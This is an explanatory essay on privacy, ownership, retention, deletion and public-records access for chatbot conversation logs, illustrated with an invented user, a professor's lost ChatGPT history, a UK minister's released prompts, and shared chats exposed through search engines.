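# Privacy, ownership and research use of chatbot conversation logs

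## What a conversation log contains and who has rights over it

A conversation log is the stored record of a user's prompts to a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the chatbot's replies and any uploaded files. The company that runs the chatbot, the provider, usually keeps a log of each conversation. Users go back to their logs to pick up old work. Providers use them to run the service, to look for misuse and often to train new models. Courts, police forces, employers, bereaved families and academic researchers want them too. The law on who may have them is patchy because legislators wrote much of it before chatbots existed.

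Search engines and email services also hold intimate records, but the law professor Theodore Christakis argues in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* that chat logs reveal more, because people type a topic into a search engine but tell a chatbot about their circumstances, their fears and whom they have not told. His longer study, Christakis (2026), *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compares five chatbots and defines the data involved broadly, to include text, files, voice recordings, metadata (the time, account, device and IP address of a conversation), memory (facts about a user that a chatbot saves and uses in later chats) and the signals that safety systems attach to a conversation.

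### From typing to deletion

Dana Whitlock, an invented user, is an American with a free personal ChatGPT account and the default settings. She types: "I'm Dana Whitlock. I drive the only school bus in Harlow Creek and I've blacked out twice since August. My brother Owen has epilepsy. If I see a doctor, will I lose my licence?"

When she sends her message, OpenAI also collects data she did not type. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the IP address, the date and time, the browser, device identifiers and the device's general location. For free accounts, OpenAI also records which advertisements the user looks at. The log then stores the reply alongside the prompt, and since the reply will probably discuss seizures and driving licences, it reveals her secret too. So far, the log has mostly been processed by machines belonging to OpenAI and the contractors that host its services, rather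 than read by people.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes classifiers, blocklists and reasoning models that scan what users write for potential problems. Trained staff read a flagged conversation together with the messages around it, and OpenAI notifies the police if they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Dana has threatened nobody, but OpenAI concedes that automated systems can miss intent and nuance, and a false alarm would lead a stranger to read her message. Flagging also creates a new record with its own retention period. Anthropic, the provider of Claude, keeps flagged chats for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven, according to *How long do you store my data?*, so a score can be kept for five years after the chat is deleted.

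People can read unflagged chats as well. OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors access user content to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models unless the user has opted out. It logs each access. It also advises users not to type sensitive information that they would not want anyone to review, but that advice is hard to follow for a person with Dana's question.

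ChatGPT may also save a memory such as "has had blackouts, drives for work". According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, saved memories are stored separately from chats, so deleting the chat does not necessarily delete the memory. Dana would have to delete both. The "Don't mention this again" button makes ChatGPT bring the matter up less often but does not delete the source.

Dana's employer could also read her chats if she had signed up with a school district email address. OpenAI could then move her account into the district's business account, where an administrator could open her chats. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) promise her notice of the move, unless the district has already warned her that it may monitor the account.

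Suppose she regrets the question and deletes the chat that evening. It disappears from her screen immediately, and OpenAI's support staff cannot restore it. According to OpenAI's guide *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company schedules the chat for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it needs to keep it for legal or security reasons or has already de-identified it and detached it from her account. A clinic letter that she uploaded may remain as a separately saved file. The guide gives specifics about backups only for saved files in business workspaces, which OpenAI may keep for up to 30 more days. A temporary chat would have stayed out of her history and out of training, though OpenAI may keep a copy of that for 30 days too.

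### Five meanings of ownership

Dana might reasonably think she owns the log, and one clause in OpenAI's terms, in effect since 1 January 2026, seems to support this. It provides that, as between user and company, "you (a) retain your ownership rights in Input and (b) own the Output". Input is what the user supplies, and Output is what the chatbot returns. OpenAI also assigns to the user all its own rights in the output, "if any".

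"Ownership" covers five separate things: copyright in the text, the rights the contract gives the user and the provider, physical control of the record, the right to a copy, and the power to delete it. Dana's position is different for each.

Copyright protects wording. Dana may hold it in her prompt, if four plain sentences are original enough to qualify. American law requires a human author, so the machine-written part of the reply may have no copyright, and the words "if any" allow for that. Copyright does little to keep the log secret, because it does not cover facts. Somebody who had read the log could tell the school district about the blackouts without copying any of its wording.

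The contract's ownership clause binds only Dana and OpenAI, not a court, an employer or a researcher who obtains the log some other way. It covers only "Content", which OpenAI defines as input and output together, so it leaves out metadata and safety scores. A few lines later, another clause lets OpenAI use the same content to provide, maintain, develop and improve its services. OpenAI's *Business Terms* have a nearly identical ownership clause but forbid OpenAI to use customers' content to develop or improve its services. A company and a private user therefore "own" their chats to the same degree but have very different control over what happens to them, because that control depends on the clauses about use rather than the ownership clause.

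OpenAI has physical control of the log, which is held on its servers and by its contractors. The company gives no warranty that content will not be lost or altered, and it may give notice and then close a free account that has been idle for a year. In most cases it caps its liability at $100 or the amount the user paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater.

Owning the output also doesn't entitle Dana to a copy of it. Where privacy statutes don't give her that right, she depends on whatever export function the product offers. She would still have an exported copy after her account closed, but exporting doesn't affect the copy OpenAI holds. She can start the deletion process, but only OpenAI can complete it, subject to the exceptions above. A court can also order the company to stop deleting data.

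### European and American law

European law mostly regulates conversation logs according to whom the information is about, rather than who owns the log. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and puts duties on the controller, the body that decides why and how to use the data. For users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) names an Irish subsidiary as controller. The policy also covers British users, but their controller is the American company.

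People have the right to access data about them, have it corrected or erased, take it to another service (portability), and object to some uses. A company can refuse erasure if it needs the data for certain legal obligations or legal claims. Portability covers only data the person "provided", which clearly includes Dana's prompt but may not include the reply. Consent is only one of several legal grounds for using data. OpenAI relies on its contract with the user for answering prompts, on "legitimate interests" (a ground that requires weighing the company's purposes against the person's rights) for improving its models, and on consent for personalised advertising.

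The United States has no general federal privacy statute. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, binds hospitals, doctors, insurers and their contractors, so it would protect Dana's question in a clinic's files but not in a personal ChatGPT account. Some states, including California, give residents rights to see and delete personal data. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when certain online service providers may disclose users' communications, but it is unsettled whether chatbot providers are among them. In its policies, OpenAI tells Europeans "You have the following statutory rights", but tells Americans that they "may have certain statutory rights", depending on where they live.

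That leaves many Americans with only the contract, which gives them little protection. OpenAI's terms send most disputes to individual arbitration and bar class actions. They also state that the privacy policy, which sets out the company's deletion periods, is not part of the agreement. The policy's promises still have some force because the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives consumers, but the commission decides whether to do so, and Dana cannot make it act.

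### Contextual integrity and de-identification

A lawful use of the log can still strike Dana as a betrayal. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity tries to explain why: people have privacy when information moves according to the norms of the setting in which they shared it. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists the five features of an information flow that matter: the type of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and the "transmission principle", or the conditions attached, such as consent or confidentiality. If Dana tells a doctor about her blackouts, both know the conditions. If a chatbot provider sends the same sentence to her school district, the information and its subject are unchanged, but the sender, recipient and conditions are not what she had in mind. The theory is harder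 to apply when Dana tells the chatbot itself, because chatbots are new and people use them as doctor, lawyer, diary and search engine within one afternoon, so it is not obvious which setting's norms apply to her message.

Providers and researchers often try to avoid the problem through de-identification, the removal of names and other details that point to a person. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, built a warning panel that lets users replace a detail with a label such as "[SSN]", make it vaguer (for instance, by keeping only the year of a birth date), or swap in a fake one. The panel recognises names, email addresses, phone numbers, physical addresses, social security numbers and dates of birth. For their experiment, they made it ignore health and financial details.

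A filter using that list would remove both names from Dana's message. The message would still describe a person who drives the only school bus in Harlow Creek, has blacked out twice since August and has a brother with epilepsy. Every parent in the town could say who that is. Working out who a de-identified record describes is called re-identification, and here it takes no technical skill. A stricter filter would also remove the town, but a later message about a named clinic or a closed road could reveal it, and a long log holds many such messages. Removing the job would protect her better, but the question would then lose its point for Dana and for any researcher who wanted to know why drivers hide illness.

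Under the GDPR, data remain personal as long as somebody could identify the individual by means they are reasonably likely to use, so deleting the name from a log does not by itself take it outside the regulation. OpenAI promises not to re-identify de-identified data unless the law requires it. This promise matters more because users can no longer delete a chat once OpenAI has de-identified it and detached it from their account.

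Owen, the brother, has never opened ChatGPT, but OpenAI now holds his first name, his diagnosis and his relation to a bus driver in a small town. In an interview study, *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), users described tasks that involved other people's data and voiced concern about it. Under the terms of use, Dana has warranted that she has every permission needed to supply her input, presumably including Owen's. If he lived in Europe, he would have rights over the data about him, but to use them he would first have to learn that the data exists. When a user connects a phone's address book, OpenAI uploads that too, including the details of contacts who have no account.

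### What users disclose and what they believe

Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults who used ChatGPT at least monthly. Of these, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email. Yet 47% had used ChatGPT for health or wellness advice, 35% for personal finances, 27% for mental health support and 13% for legal guidance. Respondents were somewhat doubtful that their chats would stay private, with agreement averaging 40 on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100.

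Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in mid-2024 and analysed answers from 906 who used chatbots at least weekly. Most reported that they did not share sensitive data, and half said they cleaned up what they typed. This result and that of Tran and colleagues can both be true, because Grosse and Ebert asked mainly about items such as passwords, phone numbers and bank details, whereas Tran and colleagues asked about topics. People may withhold identifiers but freely tell their stories, and Dana was identified from her story.

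Users often know little about what happens to their conversations after they send them. Most of the regular users in Grosse and Ebert's study did not know that providers could train models on their data, or that they could opt out. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites a survey by Malki and colleagues in which many participants misunderstood what opting out and deleting would do. According to research reviewed in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), even users who want to protect themselves may not know of the available steps, such as changing a setting in the product or removing names before sending.

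Ignorance is only part of the explanation. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues watched ten computer science students work through realistic tasks on a simulated ChatGPT. Without a warning panel, the students concentrated on the task and showed little concern for privacy. When the panel appeared, they began to protect the data, sometimes by hand. We can't infer how common this is from ten students handling invented data, but the study suggests that attention in the moment makes some difference, even among people with technical training.

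Tran and colleagues studied which uses of chat logs people would accept by giving each respondent 30 short scenarios in which somebody received their ChatGPT history. The scenarios varied the recipient, its location, the purpose, the content and the safeguards. Neither the recipient nor the purpose had a detectable effect. Respondents rated sharing with a hospital no more appropriate than sharing with a big technology company, and research no more appropriate than advertising. Collecting data without telling people lowered the appropriateness score by about 4 points out of 100, leaving personal identifiers in lowered it by 2, and skipping anonymisation lowered it by a little over 1. The researchers conclude that safeguards matter more to users than who receives the data.

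The results also support a gloomier reading. The effects are small, and even a scenario with every safeguard, a hospital as recipient and consent sought in advance scored only about 41, on the disapproving side of neutral. Asking for consent beforehand did not score significantly higher than merely informing people, so the result is better evidence for notice than for consent. The recipient's lack of effect is hard to explain under contextual integrity. Perhaps respondents object to any sharing, or perhaps they tired of reading 30 hypothetical paragraphs with seven changing details.

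Some people understand the risk and keep using chatbots anyway. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 American adults who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. All of them gave interviews, and eight also kept a diary for four weeks. Participants expected more privacy than the law gives them. Several had also given up on therapy because of the price, including one who could not afford $200 or even a reduced rate.

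## Chats as work records: a professor's lost history and a minister's released prompts

Some people store their work in a chatbot's history. Marcel Bucher, a professor of plant sciences at the University of Cologne, paid €20 a month for ChatGPT Plus and used it every day. In a column for *Nature* in January 2026, "When two years of academic work vanished with a single click", he described losing nearly everything he had kept there. He had used ChatGPT to write emails, structure grant applications, revise publications, prepare lectures and exams, and analyse students' exam answers. In passages quoted in PC Gamer's *A professor lost two years of 'carefully structured academic work' in ChatGPT*, he says he knew the chatbot could be confidently wrong, but he relied on "the continuity and apparent stability of the workspace", where he could find an old draft and carry on with it.

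In August 2025 Bucher temporarily switched off what he calls the "data consent" option to see whether ChatGPT would keep all its functions if he stopped giving OpenAI his data. By his account, all his chats immediately disappeared and his project folders emptied, with no warning and no way to undo it. He had copies of some of the material, but after contacting OpenAI's support repeatedly, he learned that the rest was permanently lost. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI cited "privacy by design", the principle that a company should build data protection into a product from the start.

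OpenAI also sent *Nature* a statement, quoted in Tangermann's *Scientist Horrified as ChatGPT Deletes All His Research*. The company confirmed that it cannot recover deleted chats, recommended personal backups for professional work, and disputed that there was no warning: "we do provide a confirmation prompt before a user permanently deletes a chat."

That reply doesn't quite answer Bucher, who described changing a setting, not deleting a chat. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, switching off the current model training setting, "Improve the model for everyone", neither deletes nor hides saved chats, including those in projects. Users who wanted to stop training and keep their history used to have to file a request on a separate privacy website, according to Beebom's *OpenAI Finally Relents; You Can Disable Model Training in ChatGPT*.

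So either the software malfunctioned, or it worked differently in August 2025 from how OpenAI describes it now, or Bucher pressed a delete button without realising it. Neither he nor OpenAI has published anything that shows which of these happened. If the software malfunctioned, OpenAI destroyed records that nobody had asked it to destroy, and it cannot defend that by citing privacy by design.

### Did OpenAI owe him a warning and a way back?

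Bucher argues that a paying subscriber could expect a warning before irreversible deletion, a limited time to recover the data, and backups. The management professor Sorin Krammer disagrees. In *Your bot of choice is not a filing cabinet*, Krammer (2026) argues that OpenAI did nothing wrong, because it deleted the data immediately and permanently at the user's request, as its documentation said it would. He argues that Bucher broke a basic rule of data management by not keeping several copies, and that sympathy for him risks making a bad habit look normal.

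Krammer is right that Bucher should have kept copies. Bucher went two years without a full backup of grant applications and exams, though he could have exported his history at any point. But Krammer's defence of OpenAI assumes that Bucher requested deletion, which is disputed, and according to OpenAI's current documentation, switching off training should not delete anything. People can also distrust a chatbot's answers and still expect their work to be saved, so there is little of the contradiction that Krammer sees in storing work there.

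Privacy law doesn't require instant, irreversible deletion either. The GDPR requires companies to erase data "without undue delay", and OpenAI already allows itself up to 30 days. It could let users restore a chat during that time without keeping any data longer than it does now. The GDPR also requires companies to protect personal data against accidental loss, which Bucher's side could cite, although it's debatable whether that duty covers a user's own misclick.

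A recovery period would put some users at risk. If someone deletes a chat because a violent partner may open the account, the partner could still find it among the recoverable chats. OpenAI could address this by offering both immediate and recoverable deletion and asking which one the user wants.

Bucher's best legal argument as a paying customer may not apply to him. A 2019 EU directive on digital content and services requires providers to supply the continuity and security that consumers can reasonably expect, and a company can't remove that protection in its terms. However, the directive protects people acting outside their trade or profession, and Bucher was using his personal subscription to do his job, which is also why the loss was serious.

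Krammer concedes that clearer warnings would have helped and that the case shows a "genuine design gap". It seems fair to blame Bucher for having no full backup and still expect a company to warn people before it deletes two years of chats. If OpenAI did show him a confirmation prompt and he clicked through it, his remaining complaint is that he had no recovery period.

### The American order to keep deleted chats

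When Bucher's chats vanished, OpenAI was under a US court order to keep chats that users had deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted them preserved for a copyright lawsuit. The magistrate judge, Wang (2025), ordered the company on 13 May 2025 to preserve and segregate all "output log data" that it would otherwise delete, whether at a user's request or to comply with a privacy law (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). Her order has no exception for users outside the United States.

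OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) confirms that the order applied to Plus subscribers but not to Enterprise and Edu customers. In Germany, the University of Duisburg-Essen's *Chat AI Login* page warned the university's users about the order. The best evidence that it reached Europe is the agreement that ended it, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. That exception would have been unnecessary if OpenAI had never set European data aside.

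The order therefore covered a Plus user in Germany in August 2025, but a copy of Bucher's chats may not have survived. If a fault wiped them, they may never have reached the segregated store. Even if they did, OpenAI said only a small legal and security team could open the store, and only to meet legal obligations, so a support agent could not have used it to restore an account. After 26 September the order no longer required OpenAI to keep European data. Any copy had probably been deleted by the time the column appeared, though OpenAI hasn't publicly confirmed this for his account.

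For a few weeks, Bucher may have had a way to seek his lost chats under the GDPR. Its right of access covers data that a company merely stores, so a formal request in August might have obliged OpenAI to look in the segregated store. Nobody seems to have tested this legal argument.

### Exports, access requests and bans

Most users can save a copy of their chats with the export function, but they have to do so before the chats are lost, because an export can't restore deleted ones. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, an export can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link for one requested in the settings expires after 24 hours. The file contains the conversations in JSON, a format meant for software, and a viewer for searching them in a web browser. People with Business, Enterprise or Healthcare accounts can't export their own chats and have to ask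 the workspace owner. OpenAI also advises anyone moving a personal workspace into a managed one to export first, since they may not be able to afterwards.

Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* describes different gaps. A Claude export leaves out the original files the user uploaded, so a biologist who spent a month discussing a spreadsheet of measurements would get back the discussion without the spreadsheet. Users can't run an export from the Claude apps on iOS or Android, and they can't load the exported data into another personal Claude account to resume their work.

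Europeans can also request access to their data under Article 15 of the GDPR. *Data Portability Revisited* (2026) explains that they can ask for the data, the purposes of the processing, the recipients and the planned retention period, and that the company must respond within one month. Article 15 applies to all personal data about the requester, although the paper describes it as covering only input and metadata, not what a company has observed or inferred about a person. That description fits the separate right to portability better. The broader reading of Article 15 could matter for Bucher, since a record of which button somebody clicked in August 2025 is also data about that person.

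The data people receive is often disappointing. In *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses*, Pöhn and Gruschka (2025) compared the data they received from major online services in 2023 with the services' privacy policies and with exports from 2018. The quality varied, and no service met every requirement. *Data Portability Revisited* adds that most companies answer in JSON, which is of little use to an average consumer. OpenAI's viewer partly fixes this problem.

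A user who deletes a chat by accident may also request it too late. OpenAI has about as long to answer a request as it allows itself to erase a deleted chat, so if the user waits three weeks before asking, the chat may be erased before OpenAI answers.

A user can also lose access to chats without deleting anything. In June 2026 rvarella, a user with years of work in ChatGPT, asked for help after a ban in the OpenAI forum thread *Account Deactivated*. OpenAI's support staff confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts, but told rvarella that the ban would stand, declined to explain it, and suggested requesting the data through the company's Privacy Portal. In another thread, *Export chats from deactivated account*, a user with upcoming law exams reported writing to the support team, privacy team and data protection officer without getting the notes back. EconoTimes' *OpenAI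 Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* collected similar but unverified complaints in November 2026.

Forum complaints give only one side and can't show how common the problem is, but OpenAI's own reply confirms that it has closed some accounts by mistake. OpenAI's guide to deactivated accounts lists the reasons for a ban and explains how to appeal, but not how to get the chats. According to Anthropic's page *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, banned users can still log in to export their data or delete their account, although Anthropic may restrict what they can export, depending on the violation. In Europe, the right of access belongs to the person rather than the account, so banned users still have it.

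### The People-First Chatbot Bill

Three advocacy groups, the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay, wrote a model bill that any American legislature could adopt. The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) would let users obtain, at any time, any of their chat logs and personal data that the provider has retained. The provider would have to supply the logs in a form that both people and machines can read, and could not punish a user for asking, for instance by charging more.

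Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar sponsored a federal version, according to EPIC (2026). The US House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), introduced on 9 July as H.R. 9619, would add a right to have logs deleted on request. It would also let people sue for up to $10,000 per violation of its privacy rules. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

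The bill would have done little for Bucher. It gives a right to logs that the provider "retains", and OpenAI told him it had retained nothing. It requires neither a warning before deletion nor a recovery period. Banned users would gain more, because the access clause makes no exception for closed accounts. The clause also doesn't distinguish between personal and workplace accounts, so an employee could apparently demand logs that an employer regards as its own, a conflict Congress would presumably have to resolve.

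Two other clauses could cause trouble for people who keep work in a chatbot. One would bar providers from keeping a log for more than five years unless the law required it. This is a sensible limit on a company that holds people's secrets, but it would eventually destroy a researcher's notes if the log were the only copy. The deletion clause in the federal version lists no exceptions, even for material that a court or a public archive needs, so an official could order the provider to erase a log that the public had a right to see.

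### When a university should keep a chat

If providers may or must delete old chats, researchers and their institutions have to preserve the important ones themselves. Krammer notes that university policies typically require researchers to store primary research materials on institutional or other secure, recoverable systems. Deciding which chats count as research materials is harder, since few people would want a university to archive every chat, including routine requests such as making an email more polite.

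The German Research Foundation's code of conduct (2019) offers a reasonable test. Under it, researchers should document the information needed to understand and check a result, and generally keep the data behind published findings for ten years. If a researcher has a chatbot sort 500 interview answers into categories, the record should include the prompt, the replies, the date and the model version, because nobody could check the categories without them. The same goes for a study of how chatbots behave. If the researcher only asks for a shorter abstract, the published abstract is probably enough. Some cases in between are harder to judge, such as a long conversation in which the chatbot suggested the hypothesis. Krammer worries that such work raises doubts about originality and who contributed what, and a saved log is the best evidence for settling them.

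By this test, much of what Bucher lost was not a research record. The funder should still have the grant application he submitted, and the journal should still have his revised paper. He lost the work that led up to them, which he called "intellectual scaffolding". It was valuable to him, but few archives would have kept it.

The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that a candidate's written exam answers are the candidate's personal data. If a chatbot's analysis affected a mark, the student might need the conversation to appeal. The student also has an interest in keeping those answers out of a professor's personal ChatGPT account. Krammer writes that ChatGPT Plus "is not GDPR-compliant". That is too sweeping, because compliance depends on who uses which data and for what. But a university is responsible for the answers to exams it sets, and it has little control over a subscription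 that a professor bought privately.

None of this justifies a university in copying a professor's whole account, which may also contain medical questions, family matters and job applications. Someone has to separate the work chats from the personal ones, as a British government department had to do in early 2025.

### Peter Kyle's prompts

Peter Kyle, then the UK's Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, had mentioned publicly that he used ChatGPT in his job. On 14 January 2025 the magazine *New Scientist* asked his department, DSIT, for his entire ChatGPT history under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which gives the public a right to information that public authorities hold. The request included a link to OpenAI's instructions for exporting the history. The requester argued that the history was government data even if the account was Kyle's personal one.

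The department refused on 11 February. DSIT explained in *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) that the export mixed prompts Kyle wrote as a minister with prompts he wrote as a private person. The Act covers information that another person holds on an authority's behalf, so it could cover official prompts in the minister's account. DSIT took this to cover only information related to the department's role or functions, relying on guidance from the Information Commissioner, the UK's regulator for information rights. The guidance cites a tribunal ruling that there must be "an appropriate connection between the information and the authority". Kyle's private chats had no such connection, so the Act did not cover them.

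DSIT sorted the chats by content rather than by who owned the account. This protects an official's private questions even when they appear alongside official ones. It also stops officials from avoiding the Act by using a personal account.

DSIT formally refused the request on grounds of cost. A central government department can turn down a request that would cost more than £600 to answer, which the rules treat as 24 hours of work. DSIT calculated that converting the JSON file of metadata into readable form and extracting the official part would exceed the limit. It said staff could stay within the limit if the magazine asked instead for a plain text copy of the official prompts and responses, which they could take from the readable HTML file. The metadata therefore seems to have been the expensive part, since the narrower request still required somebody to separate official chats from private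 ones.

*New Scientist* sent the narrower request the same day and got its answer on 11 March. DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven questions with ChatGPT's replies. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience, and which of those had the most listeners. He also asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI, what digital inclusion means (twice, in slightly different words), and how to explain antimatter and quantum physics simply.

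The first question was easy to classify because Kyle opened it by stating his office. The antimatter question contains nothing official, so DSIT must have inferred the connection from his job as science minister. Kyle was also a member of parliament and a party politician, and the Act covers neither role, so a question about podcasts could have been hard to classify in other circumstances. The release has no dates or other metadata, and DSIT did not publish the number of chats it left out or explain who sorted them. A requester who suspects a mistake can complain to the Information Commissioner, but has little to base the complaint on.

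The prompts are harmless, and the question about small businesses is the best argument for releasing them. AI adoption was part of Kyle's brief, and the public can now read ChatGPT's explanation to him, which listed a lack of government support among its ten causes. The release doesn't show whether he believed it or acted on it. Ministers may also stop asking basic questions if they expect them to be published, and it's better for a science minister to look up antimatter than to bluff.

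*Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle* (Willison, 2025) quotes *New Scientist* as saying it believed its request was the first anywhere to test whether such laws cover chatbot conversations. A data expert told the magazine that the release surprised him and could set a precedent across government, according to City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts*. The precedent is only informal, because DSIT chose to accept that the prompts were covered and no court or tribunal ruled on it. Other departments are free to argue otherwise.

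Later requests turned up less. DSIT told another requester that its other ministers had not used ChatGPT in an official capacity. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT* reports that government logs showed no visits to ChatGPT by ministers on government-managed devices. Officials keep those logs for six months, and the logs would miss a minister using a private phone, so they are weak evidence of whether Scottish ministers use chatbots.

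Two cities in Washington state have released far more. In 2025 the journalist Nate Sanford, reporting for the broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX, used the state's public records law to obtain thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from Everett and Bellingham. Officials had used the chatbot for tasks such as drafting policy documents, speeches and replies to residents.

Washington also has a more formal way to separate official records from private ones. In *Nissen v. Pierce County* (2015), the state's Supreme Court held that text messages public employees send as part of their job are public records, even on a private phone. The employees search their own phones and must explain in a sworn statement why they withheld anything as private. The same approach would suit a personal ChatGPT account, because it keeps the employer out of the private chats and gives the requester a sworn statement to challenge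 in court.

Both countries' methods work only if the chats still exist. In Britain, once someone has requested a record, it is a crime to destroy it to prevent its release, but the Freedom of Information Act does not itself require a minister to save chats before a request arrives. A minister who used temporary chats or cleared the history every week might have had nothing for DSIT to export.

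## Private chats exposed by share links and web trackers

Peter Kyle's prompts became public because a magazine asked for them under the Freedom of Information Act. In the summer of 2025, anyone could read thousands of strangers' chats by searching Google. The users had pressed a share button, and many probably thought they were sending a link to one person.

### How shared ChatGPT conversations became searchable

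ChatGPT's share button copies a conversation to a web page that anyone with its long address can open. A user might press the button to send a chat to a close friend over WhatsApp or to save it for later, according to Fast Company's *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations. Concerned?* CPO Magazine compares the shared link to a Google Doc link, which people consider at least semi-private.

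A search engine can list such a page if its crawler finds the address and the site's owner hasn't opted the page out. OpenAI kept share pages out of search results by default but had added an option to include them. Search Engine Land reports that OpenAI introduced the option quietly and hoped it would spread useful knowledge from ChatGPT. Users who pressed "Share" saw a small checkbox to "make this chat discoverable" and, in fainter text below it, "Allows it to be shown in web searches", according to The Keyword's *OpenAI removes an option that lets ChatGPT chats appear in Google search*.

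At the end of July 2025, Fast Company searched Google for part of the address used in ChatGPT share links and found nearly 4,500 conversations. Many were harmless, but in others people described addiction, physical abuse or serious mental illness. OpenAI had not attached users' names to the pages, but some users had identified themselves in the text.

OpenAI soon removed the option. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called it a "short-lived experiment" and pointed out that users had to pick a chat and then tick a box, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Flips Switch After Google Indexes Private Chats In Search*. OpenAI conceded that the feature made accidental sharing too easy and began asking search engines to drop the pages. Ars Technica's *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results* reports that Google held OpenAI entirely responsible for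 the indexing.

The first count was far too low. A researcher had already downloaded a much larger set of conversations, which OpenAI could not recall. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes the set as a mixture of relationship troubles, confidential contracts and requests for LinkedIn posts.

Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) reported that the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old web pages, also held 110,000 complete ChatGPT conversations. Deleting a shared link removed the original page but not the archived one. The Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, told Digital Digging that he would probably exclude the pages if OpenAI asked, but that it had not. A later count, in 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats*, included other companies' chatbots, so chats could be archived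 without OpenAI's checkbox.

European law requires consent to be specific and informed. The checkbox came fairly close to meeting this standard for users who read both lines, since the text mentioned web searches. But someone busy sending a link to a friend could easily have thought "discoverable" meant that the friend could find the chat. The checkbox did not mention permanent archives or strangers' datasets. A user also could not consent for other people mentioned in the chat, such as a spouse or the other party to a contract.

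### Grok, Meta AI and Claude

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had a share button with no checkbox or disclaimer. Pressing it published the chat on Grok's website, where search engines could find it, although the user had agreed only to show the chat to whoever received the link. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reports, citing Forbes, that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats by August 2025. The BBC's own search found nearly 300,000 (*Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results*). The chats included medical questions, business details and at least one password. Forbes contacted two of the users, and neither knew that their chats were public.

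Meta's AI app, launched in April 2025, exposed people's chats without a search engine, through a "Discover" feed where users could read one another's conversations. Chats stayed private unless the user pressed "share" and then "post", according to Quartz. This safeguard had two steps, like OpenAI's, and most people know what "post" means on social media. Even so, users posted questions about their bowel movements and a relative's possible liability for unpaid taxes. One added "keep this private" to posts that were already public, according to Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'*, and so probably had not knowingly agreed to publication. The security expert Rachel Tobac said people did not expect a public feed because other chatbots had none.

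The feed also made people easy to identify because the app used their Instagram or Facebook account as a login. A 404 Media reporter could trace almost all the chats to real people (*Meta Invents New Way to Humiliate Users With Feed of People's Chats*).

In June 2025 Meta added a warning: "Prompts you post are public and visible to everyone." Engadget saw it appear only the first time a user shared something. The Mozilla Foundation's *Meta* (2025), a redesign petition with more than 10,000 signatures, says that Meta required a warning screen only briefly. Anyone who read the warning and posted anyway gave reasonably informed consent. For earlier posts, Meta's only evidence of consent is that the user tapped twice to post.

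Shared Claude chats also appeared in Google searches in 2025, according to Forbes. In July 2026, Reddit users found a search phrase that again brought up a long list of shared Claude chats on Google. Some reportedly contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets (Nolan, 2026, *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot*). Anthropic replied that it doesn't give search engines a list of chats and that nobody can discover a link unless the user shares it. It said people who share a conversation "are making that content publicly accessible".

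That is accurate about the technology, but it treats sending a link to one friend as publishing the chat. The friend might paste the link into a public forum, where a search engine would find it without the user knowing. The Google search stopped working, but many of the chats were still open to anyone with the link when Nolan wrote. Providers could prevent much of this exposure by making share links expire or letting users name the people who may open them.

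### Journalists' use of the shared chats

Once the chats were public, some marketers discussed scripting Grok chats that mentioned their products, hoping to rank higher on Google. Academic researchers also collect chats, under research ethics rules that do not apply to journalists.

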